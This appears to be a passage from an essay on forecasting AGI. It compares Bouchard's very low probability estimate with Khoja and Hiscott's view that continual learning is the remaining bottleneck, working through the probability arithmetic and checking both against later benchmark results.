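In a post on frozen skills, Bouchard gives the most confident forecast of this kind, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard argues against getting rapid learning from more computing power partly on practical grounds, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that scaling up one kind of training by as much again would take five times the electricity the world now generates.

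The formula shows how much certainty this requires. If a system with broad skills has a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2032, a joint chance of 0.1% implies only a 1 in 600 chance that such a system would learn rapidly. Bouchard would presumably reject the 60% as well, but even if the chance of broad skills were 5%, the chance that such a system would learn rapidly would be only 1 in 50.

Later events have made that level of confidence hard to defend. Since Bouchard wrote, models have produced original mathematics, and Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. Someone who starts at 0.1% and sees evidence ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't should raise their estimate to about 1%. That is still low, and someone who doubts that games resemble jobs could reasonably stay at that estimate. Nobody has yet shown a system that learns a variety of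 jobs at human speed and remembers them for months.

*Continual Learning* calls AGI's arrival unpredictable because scores for memory storage show no trend. Forecasters can extrapolate a score that rises from year to year, but the memory storage score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

This is a good argument against narrow date ranges, but it doesn't rule out forecasting. If a forecaster gives the missing breakthrough a 5% to 20% chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving within five years is 23% to 67%. That range is wide but still useful to someone planning for either outcome. The premise has also become weaker, because researchers now have some early measurements of improvement between sessions, in models that use saved notes to play games and in small models that update their weights. These measurements come from different tests, so nobody can combine them into one trend yet.

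Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom co-authored the definition that produced those zeros, give a more optimistic forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They reviewed each ability on which GPT-5 lost points and thought ordinary research and engineering would fix almost all of the problems, including weaknesses in vision and a tendency to make things up. The exception was continual learning, which they expected to need a "standard breakthrough", comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, but probably not a change as deep as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

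Adam Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To score above 95%, even a system with full marks on everything else would need more than half of the ten points for memory storage.

So far, events fit the first half of this view better than the second. Khoja and Hiscott noted that models still scored below people on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and blamed perception more than reasoning. Within a year, models scored above 90% on the first two versions of that test. In continual learning, small research models still produce the best results for lasting changes to the weights. A newer model's full score, once published, may depend on whether the examiner treats a folder of saved notes as part of the system or as an outside tool. Khoja's forecast doesn't specify which.
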